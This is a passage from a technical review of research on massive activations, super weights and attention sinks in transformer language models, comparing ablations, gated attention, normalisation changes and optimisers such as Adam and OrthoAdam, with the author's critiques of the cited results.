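Massive activations can produce attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the sink from Llama 3 8B by preventing its massive activations, but models trained with other kinds of normalisation can have strong sinks and no massive activations. Even in an ordinary model, a sink can form before the massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found a sink in the attention block of layer 7, just before the feed-forward block of the same layer creates the massive activations.

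### Super weights

$W_{\text{down}}$ has so few large entries that removing a single one can ruin a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such an entry a super weight and find it by running the model once on any prompt. When the matrix multiplication produces a massive output, one product dominates the sum, so $y_k \approx w_{ki}x_i$, where $x_i$ is an unusually large input. The position of the extreme output gives the row $k$, and that of the extreme input gives the column $i$.

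The original Llama 7B has one super weight, in the third layer. The table shows how removing it affects perplexity and average accuracy over seven tests.

| Change to Llama 7B | Accuracy | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

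Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so its importance comes from its position. Removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75 per cent.

In the last row, Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation's value by hand to test whether it accounts for the whole effect. This recovered about 43 per cent of the lost accuracy, but perplexity stayed above 700. They conclude that the super weight also matters in other ways, since it affects the same dimension at every token. The true recovery may be smaller, because two of the seven restored scores equal the intact model's to the second decimal, which is hard to believe at that perplexity and looks like a copying error.

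Removing the model's super weight shifts its predictions toward common words. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's most probable next token was "the", at 9.0 per cent. BERT's predictions also shifted toward common tokens when Puccetti and colleagues removed its outlier dimensions. Damage to contextual information is a likely explanation in both cases.

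The positions of the super weights agree with the other evidence. The super weight is in layer 2, row 2533 in Llama 2 7B, and in layer 4, row 4743 in Llama 2 13B. Both rows correspond to dimensions with massive activations, and the spikes first appear in those layers. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B have theirs in the same places as the original models.

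*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* zeroed the weights at the published positions in five models, and each model's perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a four-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, evidently because choosing the most likely of four given answers requires much less of a model than predicting text.

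The same paper ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 texts and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weight positions appeared for every text, so their spikes don't depend on the prompt. The next most frequent position appeared for 63 per cent of the texts. The nine positions are spread over 12 layers, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, both in one layer, so a weight can evidently produce a regular spike without being indispensable.

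*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a counterpart in models that send each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The paper reports that a very small number of these experts are critical.

### Normalisation and the feed-forward block together

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes more of the spike to RMSNorm's learned factors. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation before the feed-forward block makes the first token's vector much longer than the others, because it is concentrated in dimensions with large factors. The feed-forward block then amplifies this vector further.

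The paper removed each component in turn. Without the normalisation, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, they appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The paper concludes that the feed-forward block is the main cause and that the normalisation determines their size. The second experiment supports the claim about the feed-forward block less strongly than it seems, because massive activations formed even without the block, so other layers must be able to produce them.

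The account is compatible with the quadratic amplifier. Sun and colleagues (2026) merged the learned factors into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ before calculating $S_k$, so a large factor appears in their analysis as a larger eigenvalue or a shift in $s$.

The paper also departs from earlier work by attributing attention sinks to the near-constant hidden state rather than to the softmax. The two explanations address different questions, since the fixed hidden state explains how a head can give one token a high score in every text, while the softmax explains why this is useful.

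To weaken the sink, the paper zeroed some of the first token's values in the input to attention, choosing the dimensions with the largest RMSNorm factors. Zeroing 10 per cent of the dimensions in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B raised its average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. The paper infers that a sink is useful but works better when somewhat weaker. The benefit from weakening the sink is less clear than the harm from removing it. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the same treatment slightly lowered the score on all five tests.

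### A single gating dimension

Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves the gate vector almost unchanged. They compared the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU in six models. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of the lengths would both be close to 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length after / before |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
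| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only Llama 2 7B, the model for which Sun and colleagues (2026) worked out the mechanism in detail, comes close to satisfying the assumption. It fails badly in the two Qwen models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and QwQ-32B.

Their own explanation starts from one dimension of the block's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, dimension 894 has a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. No other dimension of the first token reaches 2. Let $x$ be the value in this gating dimension $c$. As $x$ grows, the other dimensions matter less and less, and the entries of the two widened vectors approach $xG_{jc}$ and $xU_{jc}$, where $G$ and $U$ stand for $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. SiLU passes the positive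 gate entries almost unchanged and reduces the negative ones to nearly zero. The output is therefore approximately

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{jc}>0} G_{jc}\,U_{jc}\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama 3.2 1B, one column supplies almost the entire sum, and its large entries are in the dimensions with massive activations. Llama 2 7B has two such columns, and one of them, 7890, contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues found.

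The output is still quadratic without the assumption, so the amplifier still works. The spike depends on one to three columns, and SiLU has to be close to the identity only for the gates that feed them. The comparison in the table covers thousands of gates, most of which have little effect on the spike. The direction $s$ may also lie almost entirely along the gating dimension $c$, in which case $(s\cdot h)^2$ is approximately $x^2$.

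The two formulas differ for negative inputs. A pure square gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but SiLU blocks one of the two signs. Mao and colleagues tested this in ten sentences by overwriting dimension 894 of the first token with +25 or −25. The massive activations were present at +25 and gone at −25, as their formula predicts.

The first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 in the intact model to about 0.46 when they set the dimension to −7.5 or lower. The 0.46 figure overstates the remaining sink because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, uniform attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29.

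The experiment gives less support to the claim that this one dimension controls the spike. The share of attention stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including the values between −0.8 and 1.0 that ordinary tokens have. Ordinary tokens do not spike, so if this dimension alone controlled the spike, setting it to 0 should have removed the sink. Either other dimensions of the first token's input can also trigger the spike, or the sink does not depend entirely on the spike.

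The papers also disagree about where the spike arises in one family of models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places it in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of its chat version. Mao and colleagues place it in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning did not move the super weights in other models, so the difference more likely comes from how each paper defines the start of a spike. Mao and colleagues use the first feed-forward output with a value that is above 100 and more than ten times the median, while the other paper uses the largest jump in length from one layer to the next.

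## Models trained with changed normalisation or attention

Removing an outlier from a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, but not whether transformers need outliers at all. Testing that requires training a model designed to make outliers less likely and checking whether it predicts text equally well. Several groups have done this by changing the normalisation or the attention block, and their models usually match ordinary ones. The experiments also show that massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately, although ordinary pre-norm models tend to develop them together.

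### Heads that do nothing

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) traced outliers to attention heads that have no useful information to add to the residual stream. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. Over 97 per cent of these values occurred at separators, full stops and commas. In the head they examined most closely, almost all attention went to such tokens, and these tokens had small value vectors, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream.

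Their hypothesis links this behaviour to outliers in four steps:

1. A head with nothing to add puts its attention on uninformative tokens and learns small value vectors for them.
2. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so keeping attention off all other tokens takes a large gap between scores. With 128 tokens, the others together get 1 per cent of the attention if the gap is 9.4, and 0.01 per cent if it is 14.1.
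3. LayerNorm limits the size of the values that enter the attention block. To produce a large gap anyway, the feed-forward block before it has to output extreme values.
4. Because the weights never reach zero, training keeps pushing the gap wider, and the outliers grow.

Some researchers doubt that attention sinks are always idle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the idle-sink interpretation with one in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks often gather context from the preceding words, so attention to a full stop may be useful.

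Bondarenko and colleagues tested their hypothesis by giving heads two easier ways to do nothing. The clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\text{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every weight below about 2.9 per cent becomes exactly zero. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which removes the pressure in step 4.

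The other change is a gate. For each token and head, a small linear layer computes a number $G(x)$, and the model multiplies the head's output by its sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sigmoid}(G(x))\odot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A gate value near zero suppresses a head's output regardless of where the head attends. The table compares models that Bondarenko and colleagues trained from scratch. The first two rows of results for each model give perplexity, and the vision transformer's scores are percentage accuracy.

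| Model | Measure | Standard | Clipped softmax | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Perplexity | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| | Perplexity in 8 bits | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| | Largest activation | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| OPT-125M | Perplexity | 15.84 | 16.29 | 15.55 |
| | Perplexity in 8 bits | 21.18 | 37.20 | 16.02 |
| | Largest activation | 340 | 63.2 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer | Accuracy | 80.75 | 80.89 | 81.01 |
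| | Accuracy in 8 bits | 69.24 | 79.77 | 79.82 |
| | Largest activation | 359 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

The gate worked in all three models, while the clipped softmax made OPT worse. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the OPT result. It may be because each token in OPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which leaves early tokens with few to attend to. The tenth token spreads its attention over ten tokens, so the average weight is 10 per cent. That is far above a cut-off chosen for full-length texts, so clipping hardly helps there.

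The gate was less successful in a larger OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. It reduced the largest activation from 428 to 67.2, but 8-bit conversion still raised perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95. Without the gate, conversion raised perplexity from 12.13 to 989.6.

### Explicit key and value biases

In Llama 2, a spike token gives each head a nearly constant key and value. Sun and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model would still develop massive activations if it had such constants from the start. They gave every head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, which act like an extra token that is always present:

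$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" (Sun et al., 2024) compares three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with attention biases, which are learned key and value vectors added to each attention head. All three reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this score perplexity, but for a model of this kind it must be the loss. Only the model with the biases had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the added keys, even in the first layer.

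The learned sink token probably failed to prevent massive activations because it passes through the network like any other token. Each head still has to compute the sink's key from the token's hidden state, whereas $k'$ is a key the head can use directly.

Three simpler designs did not remove massive activations either. The first set both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The second added an extra dimension to queries and keys, and the third added a constant vector to the head's output. Besides a constant output, the head therefore needs to control how much attention it withholds from the text. A key fixed at zero gives it little control because the key's score is zero for every query.

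### Measuring sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* introduced the sink ratio that later papers use. In head $h$ of layer $l$, let $A_{i,1}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to the first token of a text with $T$ tokens. The average of these weights is

$$\alpha_1^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}^{l,h}$$

and the sink ratio is the share of all $L \times H$ heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

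$$\text{sink ratio} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big(\alpha_1^{l,h}>\epsilon\big)$$

The paper uses $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. A head can therefore count as a sink head without giving the first token most of its attention, though 0.3 is well above the 0.07 that token would get if attention were spread evenly. The text length must be fixed because the ratio tends to fall in longer texts. Llama 2 7B has a sink ratio of 92.5 per cent.

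The same paper trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, and different forms of attention.

| Attention | Sink ratio, first token | Sink ratio, learned key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | | 3.73 |
| Learned key and value | 0.0% | 72.8% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Constant added to the output | 17.5% | | 3.73 |
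| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to one | 0.4% | | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | | 3.74 |

Adding a learned key with its value vector fixed at zero was enough to move the sink away from the first token and prevent massive activations. Attention to this key contributes nothing to a head's output, which supports the idea that heads use sinks to add nothing to the hidden state. Fixing the value at a large vector instead moved the sink back to the first token.

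The last two rows isolate the effect of making the attention weights sum to one. A sigmoid converts each score to a weight separately, so a head can give every token a low weight. Sinks and massive activations both disappeared in the sigmoid model, but sinks came back when the weights were rescaled to sum to one. At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid without rescaling cut the sink ratio from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

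### Separating spikes from sinks at 7 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of such comparisons. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on web text, changing one part of the design at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) amount to 10 billion. Their sink ratio counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text passes the threshold, so it can also detect sinks at delimiters.

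| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, input normalisation on queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Conditional gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One conditional gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
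| Fixed gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Older feed-forward block (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Sandwich normalisation keeps the usual RMSNorm before each block and adds another after it, which limits the length of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. With 4,096 dimensions and a learned factor of 1, a block can add at most 64 to any one dimension. An activation of 520 would therefore take at least nine blocks to build up, whereas a single block can create the spike in Llama 2 7B. With sandwich normalisation, the largest activation fell by 86 per cent, but the sink ratio barely changed.

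DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each value separately. A huge value in one dimension no longer shrinks the others, so it cannot make different tokens' inputs to the attention block similar. Massive activations nearly vanished, although the maximum of 153 could still meet the loose definition if the median were below about 0.15. Attention sinks became more common, and the first token was still the sink. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies" that they do not identify.

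**Gates.** A conditional gate depends on the current hidden state. Giving each head, or each channel (one number in a head's output), its own conditional gate nearly eliminated both sinks and spikes. Most sinks remained when the gate's values were learned but fixed, or depended only on a token's position or embedding. A single conditional gate shared by all heads suppressed the spikes but left a sink ratio of 31.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks act as a makeshift gate that adjusts each head's contribution to the context.

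**Feed-forward type.** Every design in the table developed both phenomena to some degree. The block used in Llama, which multiplies two functions of its input, and the GeLU block, which does not, produced spikes of almost equal size. Multiplication is therefore one efficient way to produce a spike, but it isn't necessary. The models with linear layers or attention alone built up their spikes over several layers, and the spikes stayed below 700.

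**Head size.** With 32 heads, raising the length of each head's keys from 8 to 128 numbers increased the sink ratio from 4.1 to 46.0 per cent and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818. It also made the attention blocks larger and lowered perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1. A fairer comparison keeps the total size constant:

| Heads × size | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
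| 512 × 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 128 × 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 32 × 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 16 × 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

Sun and colleagues explain that longer keys leave more room to separate the sink's key from all the others. But the ratio is the share of heads that have a sink, and the number of such heads falls as keys get longer, from an average of about 56 per layer in the first model to eight in the last. Small heads can evidently form a sink, though they are less likely to have one.

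Ordinary training settings also had large effects. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8 per cent. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63.3 per cent but halved the largest activation to 1,848, although Bondarenko and colleagues predicted that outliers would grow with longer training. Each setting has only one reported result, so small differences such as 46.0 against 44.7 per cent mean little. The fixed gate reduced the largest activation to 1,922, but training settings alone can produce a reduction of that size. The drops to about 200 or less, and the sink ratios near 5 per cent under conditional gates, are much harder to attribute to chance.

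### Fewer sinks, larger spikes

Sun and colleagues changed the training loss, rather than the normalisation or attention, to test their idea that sinks help heads to ignore distant text. They trained models in which only predictions late in a text counted towards the loss.

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
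| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The sink ratio fell as they expected, and they conclude that short contexts in training cause most sinks. They do not discuss the rise in the spikes, which grew tenfold in the second row. This rise fits poorly with the view that models create massive activations in order to form sinks, because the spikes should then have shrunk when there were far fewer sinks.

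The measurement may explain part of the puzzle. The sink ratio covers only the first 64 tokens of a text, but the training loss for these models included only predictions from position 1,024 or 2,048 onwards. Tokens at these later positions might still attend heavily to the first token. Measuring the ratio there would show whether the sinks have gone.

The extra growth may also do nothing for attention, because RMSNorm turns spikes of 3,818 and 38,470 into nearly the same input.

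Even without this experiment, we know that a model can form sinks without massive activations, because sandwich normalisation and DynamicTanh remove most of the spike and leave the sinks. The evidence for spikes without sinks is weaker because it comes from the models with restricted loss.

These comparisons show that a transformer can learn to predict text about as well without massive activations or without most sinks, at least as measured by perplexity after fairly short training. But because changing the architecture also changes what else the model learns, they cannot establish what massive activations do in an ordinary model.

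### Gradient sinks

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, make the same objection and look for the missing connection in training. A normalised hidden state has the same length whether or not it contains a spike, so it is not obvious why training produces such large values. They propose that spikes protect the sink token from large gradients, the signals that determine how each part of the network changes during training.

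Let $g_t$ be the gradient that reaches a head's output at token $t$, and $a_{ts}$ the weight that token $t$ gives to the sink $s$. The gradient of the sink's value vector is then

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_{ts}\,g_t$$

If 1,000 later tokens each put half their attention on the sink, any component their gradients share adds up at the sink to 500 times its size at a single token. Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. In models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, they found that value gradients peak sharply at the first token and key gradients have a smaller peak there.

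The gradient that RMSNorm passes back to a hidden state is roughly inversely proportional to the state's size. In this account, attention sinks form first, and massive activations grow in response to the gradients the sinks produce.

To test this, Chen and Yao added another way to weaken the gradient. Their V-scale method replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

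where $C$ is a learned positive number for each head. Long vectors hardly change, but short ones, which are typical of sinks, shrink and pass back much less gradient. Models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, and the first token's hidden state was clearly smaller. Their loss was slightly lower than that of the standard models.

The result fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because V-scale also changes the forward computation. It makes the sink's value vector even shorter, so a head can more easily add almost nothing to the output, and that alone might reduce the need for a spike. A stricter test would weaken the gradient during training and leave the value vectors as they are. The theory also does not easily explain the models with restricted loss. Their weaker sinks should create less gradient pressure, unless later tokens in those models still have strong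 sinks.

### Limiting the mixing of tokens

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that sinks and massive activations both keep attention from mixing the hidden states of different tokens too much in the forward pass. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens.

A head might need both an attention sink and a massive activation. The sink reduces the other tokens' contributions, but it also adds its own value vector to the output. If that vector carried the meaning of the first word, the head would copy this meaning into every later token. A massive activation prevents this by keeping the vector nearly constant.

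This account predicts that an attention sink does not require massive activations if the sink token has no value vector. In the paper's experiments, removing the sink token's value vector restored attention sinks even when massive activations were fully suppressed. The learned keys with a value of zero also fit this prediction.

The paper also claims to explain why key and value biases, gates and normalisation layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. Whether gates preserve sinks depends on their design, since the conditional per-head and per-channel gates removed nearly all sinks in the 7-billion-parameter models.

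### Gated attention in larger and released models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates at a larger scale. Most of their comparisons used a model trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The table gives the first token's average share of attention and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

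| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the head's output, per channel | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the head's output, per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Fixed, independent of the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
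| On the output, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The pattern matches the later 7-billion-parameter results. A gate on the value vectors removes most of the massive activation but leaves much of the attention sink, which Qiu and colleagues take as evidence that sinks do not require massive activations. In their own figures, attention to the first token falls by more than a third with this gate, although they write that the gate does not reduce it.

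A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, whereas a gate on the output depends on the token that is attending. An output gate can therefore suppress a head's output separately for each attending token. Qiu and colleagues think this is why output gates remove attention sinks more effectively than value gates.

Gating also has benefits besides removing sinks. The gate in the last row can never close, so it leaves sinks and spikes almost intact, yet it achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate adds between two matrices. Normalising each head's output, which also adds such a step, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

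Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training at a high learning rate failed without the gate but worked well with it. For models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the difference was largest on long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test at the full length, compared with 31.7 for the standard model. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal (79.8 and 79.5). Sinks may therefore do little harm at the lengths a model was trained on but adapt badly when the method for encoding position changes.

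Developers have since built both remedies into released models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has weaker sinks than the other models examined in the paper. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learnable sinks, which are extra terms in the softmax that absorb attention but are not tokens. It has no sinks on real tokens. It also has no massive activations, but some of its dimensions are still large across many tokens, so removing massive activations does not remove every kind of outlier.

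DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, also has a learned sink term. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that this term does not absorb all the surplus attention and that the first token can still receive a substantial share.

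## Models trained with changed optimisers: why outliers sit in single dimensions

Changing a model's normalisation or attention affects how large its outliers grow, but this does not explain why a huge value sits in one dimension, such as 1415 in Llama 2 7B, rather than being spread across many. The architecture treats the two cases almost identically. Much of the evidence points to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, though normalisation factors and attention sinks also contribute.

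### Rotating the residual stream

Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^\top R = I$, and replace every hidden state $h$ with $Rh$. Each block reads the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes to it through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Change these to $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $RW_{\text{out}}$. The block then receives the same input as before,

$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

and adds $RF_i(h_i)$ instead of $F_i(h_i)$, so the stream remains a rotated copy of the original:

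$$Rh_i + RF_i(h_i) = Rh_{i+1}$$

If the embeddings and the unembedding matrix rotate too, every prediction stays the same.

RMSNorm's division preserves this symmetry because a rotation does not change a vector's length, and therefore does not change its root mean square. *ARO* (2026) describes the result as an exact symmetry of modern transformers. RMSNorm's learned factors depend on the axes unless they are all equal, but a pre-norm model can merge them into $W_{\text{in}}$, so they do not restrict what it can compute. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the component along one fixed direction.

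A value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 dimensions is therefore equivalent to a value of about 16 (1,000/√4,096) in every dimension. Nearly all directions mix many dimensions, so unless something favoured the axes, training would almost always spread the outlier across many dimensions.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters directly against the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter $\theta_i$, one of its gradient ($m_i$) and one of its squared gradient ($v_i$), and updates it by

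$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. A parameter with small gradients therefore takes steps about as large as one with large gradients.

Suppose two parameters have a gradient of (1, 0.1). Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, so it moves along the direction (1, 1), about 39 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that one of them lies along the gradient, the second component is zero and Adam moves exactly along the gradient. SGD takes the same step in both coordinate systems.

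*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient coordinate, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, with the coordinates inside each attention head rotated in one of them. The two models in each pair continued to match under SGD but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent.

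Reordering the axes does not affect Adam, so it does not inherently favour one dimension over another. This is consistent with *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), which compared three Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between the three largest dimensions at each model's sink token. In one of these models, the eventual top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

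### Training in rotated coordinates

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks the symmetry. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of those dimensions exceeded 6 at some token. They used kurtosis to detect alignment with the coordinate axes. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector are approximately normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3, but the model's hidden states had a far higher kurtosis.

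The researchers first replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one learned scale factor for all dimensions and no mean subtraction. The model learned equally well, but its outliers were at least as extreme. They also ruled out limited numerical precision as the cause, partly because rotating a trained model barely changed its loss.

Two more models had fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both learned as well as the standard model, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

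In the model with the shared rotation, however, the outliers had only spread across dimensions. They were as extreme as in the standard model when Elhage and colleagues measured the vectors in the coordinates the blocks compute in. With independent rotations, only a small excess remained, mostly in early layers. Strong outliers therefore seem to require many blocks that share the same axes and build on each other's outputs.

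Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed single-dimension outliers to Adam because they considered it the strongest remaining source of dependence on the axes, but they did not train a model with a different optimiser.

### Replacing Adam

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, compared Adam and SGD with momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps, so poorer training alone does not explain its lack of outliers.

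Because SGD is too slow for large models, *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul et al.) introduces OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The paper uses a separate remedy for attention sinks, softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can give every token a low weight.

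They tested both changes in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters and a single normalisation factor per layer. The table gives averages over layers.

| Optimiser | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis: first token | Kurtosis: other tokens | Largest value: first token | Largest value: other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Standard | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Adam | Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 968 |
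| OrthoAdam | Standard | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 433 |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-1 nearly removed the attention sink but did not reduce the outliers at ordinary tokens. OrthoAdam greatly reduced those outliers but left the first token's massive activation largely intact. Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated. That holds for ordinary tokens, but at the first token, kurtosis came close to 3 only when both methods were used together.

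In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together cut the first token's largest value from 56,798 to 182. Spreading 56,798 evenly over even 4,096 dimensions, without changing the vector's length, would leave about 890 in each, so the whole hidden state must also have become much shorter. Under the crudest 8-bit conversion tested, the model's perplexity rose from 13.3 to 13.5, while the standard model's rose from 13.4 to 45.1.

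### Spread out or gone

Kurtosis alone usually cannot settle whether an outlier has disappeared, as an identity derived by He and colleagues makes clear. Let $X$ hold the hidden states of $n$ tokens, one per row, scaled so that the mean squared value is 1. Then

$$n^2d\,\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

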